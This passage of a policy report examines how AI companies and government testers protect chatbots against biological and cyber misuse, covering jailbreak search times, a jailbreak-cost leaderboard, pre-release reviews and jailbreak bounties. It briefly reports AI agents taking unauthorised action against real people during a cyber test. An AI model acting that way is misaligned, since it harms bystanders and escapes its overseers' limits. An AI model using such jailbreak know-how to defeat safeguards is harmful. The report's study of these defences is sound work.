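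The results also go out of date quickly. The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic released newer models before it ended. When Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, the models participants had used for most of the trial were no longer the best available. In August 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased model that beat every earlier score on the Virology Capabilities Test. A higher score does not guarantee more success in a laboratory, but it makes a reassuring result from 2025 less relevant.

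Anthropic has also become less sure how much its models could help with dangerous biology. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reported in September 2026 that the company considered its 2025 models well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user, but could no longer give that assurance about its current ones. It had blocked a request for help with a grant application to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Such research can support vaccine work, so the request does not show that anyone planned an attack. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company now says its models may significantly help people who pose a threat, though the models do not meet its rewritten threshold for new weapons.

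After learning the laboratory results, the forecasters lowered their median forecast of a major outbreak only modestly, from 0.3% to 0.2%. They had expected 27% of AI users to complete the core tasks, and the virologists among them had expected 40%. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which a quarter of AI users succeeded and only 5% of the others did. That result would raise their median forecast to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk. It makes sense that the risk would rise less than laboratory success, since most people who could make a virus have no wish to release one and some outbreaks would begin by accident. The forecasters agreed more closely after seeing the results and one another's forecasts, so evidence can narrow the disagreement that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

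### Attacks on software

The gap between having a plan and carrying it out is much smaller for cyber misuse, because attack code can do damage as soon as someone runs it. According to research listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received them. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

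AI systems are also improving quickly on longer attacks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* describes work by Lyptus Research on how long a human would need for the tasks that AI can complete. That length has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024 and had reached about three hours for the best models tested. One of them reached 10.5 hours with a larger computing budget. The UK AI Security Institute tests models on simulated company networks, but these have no active defenders, so models that succeed there may still fail against a well-protected company.

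Attackers have already used AI in real campaigns. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (August 2026) reported that researchers at the company Dream had found open-source AI agents behind an automated attack on Taiwan's government. Anthropic reported in September that spyware vendors, state-sponsored groups and others had misused its models, and that lone individuals could now pose threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable, so they show that such misuse happens, but not how often, how much money victims lost, or how much the attackers would have achieved without AI.

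A company could estimate the cost of ordinary cyber misuse by counting attacks, measuring the losses and comparing attackers who used AI with those who did not. Underreporting would be a problem, but more cases would improve the estimate. That method fails for a rare attack that shuts down hospitals or payment systems across a country. Suppose 1,000 small attacks a year cost $1 million each, and there is a 1% yearly chance of one attack costing $100 billion. Each kind of attack has an expected cost of $1 billion a year. But there is a 90% chance that ten years of records would contain no large attack, and a company relying on those records would count only half the expected harm. For rare attacks, as for epidemics, forecasters have to reason from the steps an attacker must complete, similar past events and expert judgment.

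Cyber safeguards are also difficult because attackers and defenders often ask for the same help. A classifier that blocks requests to find flaws may slow the people trying to repair them, so false refusals can cause harm. Biology has this problem too, since vaccine researchers study dangerous viruses, but a software company can sometimes use an AI model to find and fix a flaw within days.

### How open-weight models limit what safeguards avert

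A safeguard on a closed model averts less harm if an attacker can soon download an equally capable model without one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Developers of open-weight models can train them to refuse harmful requests, but people who download them can often undo that training easily.

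Other estimates of the cyber gap are similar. The US government's testing body, CAISI, found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had cyber abilities like those of a closed model from February. Lyptus Research put the lag at 5.7 months, and Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. The estimate depends partly on the method. *How far behind are open models* records when open models pass particular scores on individual tests, and one of its comparisons gave a gap of about ten months.

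Researchers know less about the gap in biology. Epoch AI found that open-weight models lagged closed ones in general ability by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives a similar figure, and found that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of its dangerous biology questions, while the best closed models refused almost all of them. With a lag of a few months, today's open-weight models have probably overtaken the closed models used in the 2025 laboratory trial. If those closed models gave novices little help, open models of equal ability should not be very dangerous to release, but the trial did not test the more capable open models that people can download now.

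The experts who forecast a fall from 1.25% to 0.4% assumed that governments would require frontier models to stay closed, which governments have not done. Screening DNA orders has the advantage that it can stop attackers regardless of which model they used.

A few months' delay still has value. Suppose a safeguard would avert 21,250 expected deaths a year, as in the middle row of the table, but an unguarded model of equal ability appears after four months. The safeguard then averts about 7,100 deaths before attackers can switch. When the company protects its next model too, attackers remain four months behind. If the danger doubles every year as models improve, this lag lowers the risk at any moment by about 21%. If the danger doubles every six months, the reduction is 37%, so delay is worth more when models are improving quickly.

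Defenders can also use the gap, which the UK institute describes as a chance to prepare with the best closed models before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. This argument is strongest for software, where a few months can be enough to find a flaw, repair it and distribute the fix. A new vaccine or a law on DNA orders usually takes longer, so for biology the benefit depends more on whether governments are already preparing. Even in software, some defenders move slowly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, a critic of open release pointed out that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as a ransomware gang can. The head of Hugging Face argued that open models also help defenders. His company had used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's models broke in.

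The gap could widen again if developers of open-weight models become more cautious. In August 2026 Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3. By October Epoch AI ranked it as the leading open-weight model, so any delay was short.

### What would reverse the ranking

Comparing biological safeguards with better care for people in distress requires some bold assumptions. The experts' forecasts imply that strong measures would cut the yearly chance of a major epidemic by 0.85 percentage points. If AI has a one-in-ten chance of becoming as helpful as they imagined, AI safeguards and DNA screening each provide half of the reduction, and open-weight models cancel half of the safeguards' benefit, then the safeguards cut the yearly chance by about 0.021 percentage points.

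If the average epidemic killed 100,000 people, that cut would save about 21 lives a year in expectation. It would save about 530 if the average were 2.5 million deaths and 4,250 if it were 20 million. Better replies to ChatGPT users who show signs of suicidal planning would save about 620 lives a year if they prevented one death per 100,000 cases. On these assumptions, the biological safeguards save more lives only if the average epidemic kills more than about 2.9 million people. If better replies prevented only one death per ten million cases, they would save about six lives a year, fewer than the biological safeguards would save even at the minimum toll of 100,000 deaths per epidemic.

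The chance that AI becomes this helpful matters just as much. If AI were certain to become this helpful, the average epidemic would have to kill about 290,000 people for the biological safeguards to match the 620 lives. If the chance were one in a hundred, the average epidemic would have to kill 29 million. A company that accepts Righetti's average and thinks powerful biological help is likely should therefore give biology priority. A company that expects novices to keep failing in the laboratory, and leaves out the largest epidemics, has good reason to work on suicide first. Neither calculation includes the humiliation of people in sexualised images, or other harms short of death.

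Most of the measured damage from cyber misuse is financial, so comparing it with biological misuse requires putting a dollar value on lives. Righetti uses about $8.75 million per life, a figure from the US government's emergency agency. At that rate, cyber safeguards would have to prevent about $5.4 billion in losses a year to match saving 620 lives, and about $37 billion to match the 4,250 lives. The case for cyber safeguards depends less on an unprecedented disaster than the case for biological ones, since attackers are already using AI. But the cyber case would weaken if AI helped defenders repair software faster than attackers could exploit it, or if attackers moved to open-weight models.

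The evidence that misuse is already happening is therefore stronger for cyber, while the worst plausible outcome is much larger for biology. Better data could change either judgment. Forecasters expect that about 7% of AI users would complete the core tasks if the laboratory trial were repeated with 2026 models. A result near 25% would be a strong reason to put biological safeguards first, and another result near 5% would strengthen the case for moving some effort from those safeguards to harms that are already killing people.

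## Whether government testing changes which safeguards companies strengthen

Government testers can check how well a chatbot's safeguards stop it from helping with a biological weapon, which reporters cannot do. The testers have specialists in weapons and hacking, companies lend them unreleased models, and they can report a weakness without publishing it. They could therefore give companies quick feedback on catastrophic misuse, as newspapers do on offensive text.

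Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests AI safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model or fix one.

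### How the institutes get access

Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements. The American institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply models with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can measure what the models could do if their safeguards failed.

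Adam Beaumont (2025), the director of the UK institute, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had tested more than 30 models. It works with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere, and has worked with Microsoft since May 2026.

In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both let government testers see how their safeguards work, rather than giving them only a finished model. The companies provided prototypes of their safeguards, unprotected versions of their models and their internal rules on forbidden requests. Testers could also see how the screening systems judged each attempt, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. A real attacker has none of these advantages, so a weakness that government testers find in a day might take an outsider much longer to find.

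This kind of testing can itself be dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a 2026 incident in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test. The institute has since tightened the security of its tests.

Companies have no duty to act on the results of government tests. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the findings help companies make "risk-aware deployment decisions", and NIST refers to "voluntary product improvements". Outsiders might not know if a company ignored a warning. For its first two years, the UK institute shared its results mainly with the government and the companies, and its first public report on trends did not name the models whose safeguards it compared. This discretion probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but it also spares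 a reluctant company the embarrassment that might make it act.

### Who chooses the categories

The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to the government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

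Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work "won't change". In a letter published by UK Parliament (2025), he told a select committee chair that others were dealing with bias and free speech. But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warned in The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* that the change could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". People turned down by biased hiring systems already have few advocates, and could now expect less help from a government body with the skills to investigate.

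The institute still studies some everyday harms. Since changing its name, it has published work on fraud, child sexual abuse material, flattery by chatbots and the information chatbots give voters. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a survey of 2,028 people in the UK, a third of whom had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year. But measuring how many people use AI this way is different from repeatedly attacking a company's safeguards until the company fixes them. The institute's most detailed published work on that kind of testing concerns biology and hacking.

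CAISI got its present name and remit in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", assess foreign AI systems, and represent American interests against "burdensome" regulation abroad. "Demonstrable" is an awkward standard for rare catastrophes, because a tester can demonstrate that a model has a dangerous ability but not how likely anyone is to use it.

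Neither government said in its announcement how the harms it included compare in probability or size with those it left out. Both lists feature biological and chemical weapons prominently even though no AI-assisted attack with them has made headlines, so the lists partly correct for press coverage. The British list also includes child abuse images, which get a lot of coverage.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

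The UK institute's December 2025 trends report gives the best measure of a change in protection. An expert took about 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests in one leading model, using a weakness that was already public. In another model, released six months later, an expert took more than seven hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

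The UK government presented this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between "model generations", which is a broad conclusion to draw from two models. The institute chose them as an example and did not say that they came from the same company. Luck also affects how long a single search takes. If a tester has the same chance of success in every minute of work, then at the usual 95% confidence level, a 40-fold gap between two searches is consistent with a true gap of anything from almost none to about 1,600-fold. The fact that the later model required a new jailbreak is stronger evidence than the 40-fold figure.

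Comparing safeguards within one model is more useful for judging priorities, because the company and date are the same. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, a researcher from the UK institute said that a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, while one for other harmful requests took about ten minutes. The researcher attributed the gap to "dedicated investment from companies" in safeguards against a narrow set of requests. A model can therefore look very robust in its maker's safety report even though people post toxic replies from it on social media soon after its release.

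A company that cared only about embarrassment would have made those toxic replies hard to get, so the five-hour figure is good evidence that at least one company put more effort into biological safeguards than fear of bad headlines alone would have prompted. Some of the gap has another cause, however. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a category with few honest uses may be easier to block without annoying customers. That could explain much of the difference between biological weapons and hacking, since programmers routinely ask innocent questions about security flaws. It explains less of the difference between biological weapons and toxic abuse, which also has few honest uses. The institute found that safeguards were uneven even within a single category, with models answering some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

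Protection also varied among companies. Basic jailbreaks that anyone could look up worked on some recent models, while specialists needed many hours to break others. The institute attributed this mainly to how much effort companies put into building and testing their defences, and to which models they chose to protect best.

The institute also checked whether more capable models are harder to fool. Using attacks from a public competition, it compared models' robustness with their scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The R² was 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Companies therefore cannot expect a more capable model to be better protected. The institute gave no equivalent figure for effort, which would require spending data that companies rarely publish. Its explanation is plausible and comes from people who have worked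 closely with several companies, but the R² doesn't prove it.

The institute also warned that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because the answer could be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. In the laboratory trial, for example, novices gained little from unprotected models. Seven hours is also short for somebody planning an attack over months. But the institute expects a novice to take far longer than its own experts, and every failed attempt gives the company another chance to notice and ban the account.

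### What testers found in 2026

The unevenness continued into 2026, when the UK institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of three models OpenAI released that summer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours. The jailbreaks appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact, and some worked on long tasks such as searching for security flaws. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix each reported jailbreak before the launch, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

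OpenAI's own results also point to stronger protection in biology. Its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the biological cases it should have caught in a deliberately difficult test, compared with 80.6% of the cyber cases. The two sets contain different questions, so the gap is only a rough measure of the difference in protection.

An outside test of the same model's biology safeguards produced worse results. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that the model refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, while the best models refused more than 90%. It answered 99% of the safe prompts correctly. SecureBio and OpenAI may draw the line between dangerous and acceptable questions in different places, which would explain part of the difference in their results. Still, a government tester who measures only how long a jailbreak takes could miss dangerous questions that a model answers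 without one.

In July 2026, FAR.AI ranked four companies' models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The researchers automatically combined known jailbreak techniques, ran several hundred thousand prompts, and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The ranking can be compared to each company's history with the two institutes.

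| Model tested in July 2026 | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak | Its maker's earlier dealings with the institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | None found; more than $14,000 | US agreement in 2024; detailed access to its safeguards for both institutes by 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | None found; more than $14,000 | US agreement in 2024; detailed access to its biological safeguards for the UK institute in 2025 |
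| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Under $300 | Models tested by the UK institute by late 2024; wider UK partnership in 2025; US agreement in May 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | $58 for every field tested; $24 for cyber alone | US agreement in May 2026 |

The dollar figures are for an unskilled attacker using FAR.AI's tools. For some models, an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The difference in method also explains how GPT-5.6 Sol could withstand FAR.AI's attacks even though the UK institute broke its cyber safeguards in every round. The institute's experts could see inside the safeguards and adapt their attacks, and before releasing the model widely, OpenAI had repaired the weaknesses they reported.

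### Which repairs came from the tests

FAR.AI's ranking and the two times from the UK report show how strong safeguards were, but not who made them stronger. Evidence that testing itself changed anything has to come from cases where an institute reported a specific weakness and a company then fixed it.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). In May 2025 the UK institute began attacking the biological safeguards for ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, which OpenAI released that July and August. The two teams met about once a week. OpenAI strengthened its prototypes after each round, and the testers tried again. In response to more than a dozen detailed reports from the testers, OpenAI changed some product settings that had let harmful material through unchecked, corrected how it enforced its policies, and retrained its classifiers. Because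 OpenAI made changes between rounds, at least some must have come before the releases.

The UK institute judged that the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Its testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and their attempts triggered many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker who did the same.

Anthropic let both institutes test early versions of its Constitutional Classifiers on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some of them individually, but says one universal jailbreak prompted it to redesign the structure of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of weakness. It did not say which repairs came before which release.

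The quickest repair followed testing by CAISI, which found two flaws in ChatGPT agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate that user on other websites. An attack using the flaws worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Most of the safeguards in dispute address a different problem, which is customers harming other people.

These accounts come mainly from the companies, which, like the institutes, have an interest in describing a productive partnership. NIST has cited the companies' posts as evidence of its own effect, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* directs readers to the same posts. Nobody has published how long it took to jailbreak a model before and after each government report. OpenAI does report that a jailbreak its own automated search found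 in GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks at first and on none after repairs.

Other testers might have found the same weaknesses. OpenAI says it put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns in 2025, and it hired four private firms to attack GPT-5.6. Given their skill and access, the government testers probably found some weaknesses that the others would have missed, but the number is unknown.

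Nearly all these repairs strengthened safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI had already decided to build. When testers report a weakness in a biological classifier, engineers can retrain it. If a company has no classifier for a category, the company has less to repair, and testers would have to persuade it to start a new project. Government testing has therefore done more to improve protection in the categories companies had already chosen than to change which categories they choose.

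Nuclear weapons are an exception. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, on a classifier for nuclear misuse and deployed it on Claude. OpenAI had stopped treating nuclear weapons as a tracked category, partly because of the secrecy around them. A government with the classified information can help a company build a safeguard that the company could not properly design or test alone.

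### Whether less access meant less improvement

The two companies that gave the deepest access in 2025 had the strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's ranking, and xAI, which signed with CAISI less than three months before the ranking, had the weakest. But breaking the safeguards on Google DeepMind's model still cost less than $300, even though the company had been working with the UK AI Security Institute since at least November 2024, when the institute named it among the companies that had helped test their most advanced models. Perhaps giving testers access to a model does little to improve protection unless they can also study its safeguards and the company acts on their reports.

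The comparison can't settle the question because it covers only four companies. It also measures how strong the safeguards were in one month, with no earlier scores to show which companies improved. A company that cares about misuse is likely to spend more on safeguards and invite more testers, so companies with more testing would tend to have stronger safeguards even if testing had no effect.

Testing could avert the most harm at the companies with the weakest safeguards, though this is uncertain. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try Grok, and if Grok is nearly as useful, another repair to Claude prevents very little harm. FAR.AI thinks every weakness it found has a known defence that some other developer already uses. If so, persuading xAI or Google to adopt existing methods would take less work than inventing new ones for Anthropic. Voluntary testing is badly suited to this because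 the companies with the most to fix can choose how much to show testers.

### The American turn to review before release

In 2026 the US government began to influence releases directly. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June opens with a commitment not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation" (White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026)), then sets up a review of the most capable models. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains that officials must create a classified test of cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

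The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify as covered models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), expected that assessments could build on CAISI's existing work. That work includes biology and chemistry, but the order defines a covered model by its cyber abilities alone, so a model that was very good at biology but mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

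Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department bypassed this process and used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal policy institute, called the action a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

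Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reported that the apparent trigger was a jailbreak that Amazon had told the government about. It called the decision arbitrary because the decision followed no formal test or agreed threshold, and noted that the government's bad relations with Anthropic made its motives hard to judge. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog doubted that export law covered the case, partly because the administration had rescinded the rule that would have placed model weights on the control list.

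If Amazon's report triggered the withdrawal, one jailbreak cost Anthropic more than two weeks of sales of its best models. The threat of a repeat gives every developer a strong reason to make jailbreaks harder to find. It also gives them a reason to keep quiet about the ones they know of and to report their rivals' weaknesses. FAR.AI's failure to break Fable 5 in July is weak evidence about the effect of the withdrawal, because there is no comparable test from before June.

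Next, on 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that it would give its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of organisations vetted by the government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) described the company as under pressure from the administration. OpenAI said that it was acting at the government's request and would continue testing in the meantime. The models were widely available by 9 July. OpenAI reported that it had dealt with everything its four private testing firms found before that launch, but those firms had started on 3 June, and the company did not say which fixes it made during the extra two weeks.

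These are clear cases of restricted releases, which the companies' own thresholds had not produced by then. They are weaker evidence that the government is steering companies toward the largest expected harms, because outsiders can't see how it decides. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which describes the scheme as voluntary "in name only". De Mooy (2026) also objected to the secrecy in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The government has some reason to keep the test questions secret, since publishing them could help attackers or let companies train for the test. But it could still publish the list of harms and what happens to a company that fails.

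The administration added outside audits in the autumn. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know what standards those auditors will apply.

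## Whether jailbreak bounties add protection or mainly demonstrate it

AI companies also pay members of the public to attack their safeguards. Software firms have long offered "bug bounties", cash rewards for reporting security flaws, and Anthropic and OpenAI now offer them for jailbreaks that get dangerous biological information out of their models. A bounty adds protection if it reveals weaknesses that the company then fixes. But it can also serve as advertising, because a company that offers $50,000 and announces no winner looks secure even if few people tried.

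OpenAI at first doubted that bounties suited model safety issues. In 2023 it offered up to $20,000 for ordinary software flaws but asked researchers to report safety issues separately, because they took so much specialist work to investigate, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. The biological bounties avoid much of that work by giving every entrant the same short test.

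### How a biological bounty works

OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) is typical. That July, OpenAI invited people with experience in attacking AI systems, in security, or in chemical and biological risk to apply with a short record of their work and a 150-word plan. Those it accepted had to sign a confidentiality agreement before trying to make ChatGPT agent answer ten questions it should refuse. The first person to get all ten answers with a single prompt would win $25,000, and the first team to do it with several prompts would win $10,000. OpenAI could also pay smaller sums for partial success.

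An entrant who gets ten forbidden answers with a single prompt has the same answers as one who uses several prompts, but the single prompt would probably work on other questions too. Both companies pay most for this generality because a novice's weapons project would involve many questions. A bounty for any forbidden answer would also attract many easy reports. A shocking reply that would embarrass the company therefore earns little or nothing, which gives entrants a reason to look for prompts that work across many questions, a rarer and more dangerous failure.

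Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger, was disappointed when Anthropic set a similar target, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps. The objection is fair, since some attackers might need help with only a few steps. Anthropic's later programme partly addresses this by paying a smaller reward, rather than nothing, for less general jailbreaks.

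### Anthropic's bounties

In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as CBRN weapons. Its private test of prototype classifiers had the same top prize, which nobody won.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a week-long public jailbreaking challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, and if the challenge had ended then, Anthropic could have reported a perfect record. Four entrants got through all eight in the last two days. Anthropic decided that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another was a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000.

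Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. The 339 includes only people who got past the first question, so more people probably tried. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimated that the four finishers each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. Passing answers contained about 70% as much of the important detail as an unprotected model's, partly because entrants moved on as soon as they passed. Entrants also had advantages that a real attacker would lack, since an automatic grader told them whether each answer was good enough and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

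Anthropic's next bounty tested classifiers the company had not yet released. The bounty, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks. It ran until 18 May 2025, four days before the launch of Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic could learn of weaknesses beforehand. Participants then moved to a new programme that tested the classifiers on Opus 4. OpenAI started its bounty tests of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 after releasing them, so the results could improve those products but not delay their release.

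Anthropic's standing bounty programme now covers only biology. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic put the top prize at $45,000 and said that an average of more than 100 people a month had actively participated since May 2025. The public terms, in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, give a maximum of $35,000.

This programme has added some protection. Anthropic learned of jailbreaks through the bounty and other outside testing, and by February it had repaired all but the most recent. It also runs a dedicated bounty before any significant change to its classifiers. But the repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped. In 2025 it had expected simple repairs to take one to ten days, and repairs for attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness to take weeks or months. The Risk Report does not give the actual repair times, so outsiders cannot tell how long each jailbreak stayed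 usable.

### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated the contest in September with the same prizes and number of questions, but added the condition that a winning prompt must not set off the company's moderation system. The next version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), opened in April with five questions. It covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a coding application, and dropped the $10,000 prize for using several prompts. In July OpenAI (2026) made this bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000.

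Cutting the test from ten questions to five should make it easier. If a jailbreak had an 80% chance of working on each question, independently of the others, it would work on all ten 11% of the time and on all five 33% of the time. The new questions may be harder, though. It is also unclear why OpenAI raised the prize. It might have done so because too few people entered, or because useful reports convinced it to pay more. Its July announcement doesn't give figures for entrants, hours spent, winners or fixes. OpenAI's biological bounties may have improved its safeguards, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for Anthropic's.

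### Prizes for different kinds of harm

| Programme | What it covers | Top prize |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public challenge, February 2025 | Chemical weapons | $20,000 |
| Anthropic, test of unreleased classifiers, May 2025 | CBRN weapons | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, standing programme | Biological weapons | $35,000 or $45,000 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons | $25,000 for each model |
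| OpenAI, standing programme, July 2026 | Biological weapons | $50,000 |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5, July 2026 | Cyber misuse | No amount announced at launch |
| OpenAI, general safety programme, March 2026 | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company information, and abuse of accounts | $7,500 |

The $7,500 figure comes from Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. That programme excludes jailbreaks, and OpenAI (2026) lists rude language as an example of a result it will not pay for. OpenAI may reward other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm. None of the programmes in the table has a set prize for showing that a chatbot encourages delusions or makes sexual images of real people, even though such failures have already hurt many people.

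The larger prizes for biological jailbreaks are therefore slight evidence that companies consider more than news coverage. But they are larger partly because the task is harder. Someone who needs 50 hours to find a biological jailbreak will want more money than someone who finds a way to hijack an AI agent in an afternoon, whatever the expected harm of each.

Anthropic started a separate programme for cyber misuse only after the American government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5. When the model returned, Anthropic invited researchers to report cyber jailbreaks and published a draft scale for grading them. The grade depends on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. A jailbreak that gives the attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest grade, regardless of the other factors. This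 scale is closer to measuring averted harm than the biological bounties are, because their prizes depend on how general and detailed the answers are, even if an open-weight model would give the same ones.

The scale also suits Anthropic's side of its dispute with the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the software flaws that Amazon's researchers had got from Fable 5, which would make the jailbreak minor. Anthropic still trained a new classifier within 18 days of the government's order. The classifier blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, and Anthropic accepted more false refusals in routine coding. The repairs may have differed in difficulty, but losing sales of its best model gave Anthropic a stronger reason to hurry than a bounty hunter's report would.

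### What the prizes buy

The prize money is trivial for a large AI company. A hundred prizes of $50,000 a year would come to 0.05% of an annual revenue of $10 billion. The top prize for a biological jailbreak is half the $100,000 that OpenAI has offered since 2025 for the most serious flaws in its ordinary software. Staff time is a better sign of priorities. In the month before launching Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams.

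The prizes may also be too small to attract the best attackers. Anthropic calculated in 2025 that its top prize, then $26,000, came to $520 an hour for a skilled person who needed 50 hours. But that rate applies only to winners. In the February 2025 challenge, $55,000 for 3,700 hours averaged about $15 an hour. Some people enter for the challenge or for their reputation, but the later programmes' confidentiality rules stop them from showing anyone what they found. OpenAI's 2025 contests also promised the full prize only to the first winner, so an expert who finished the same work a day later could get much less.

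An absence of winners therefore means little unless the company also reports how hard people tried. Suppose entrants find a universal jailbreak on average once every 1,000 hours. A contest that attracts 100 hours of work would have no winner about 90% of the time, but one that attracts 3,000 hours would have none only about 5% of the time. Nobody won in the roughly 3,000 hours that people spent on Anthropic's prototype, which is fairly good evidence that it was hard to break, at least for those who took part. OpenAI's announcements give no basis for a similar judgment.

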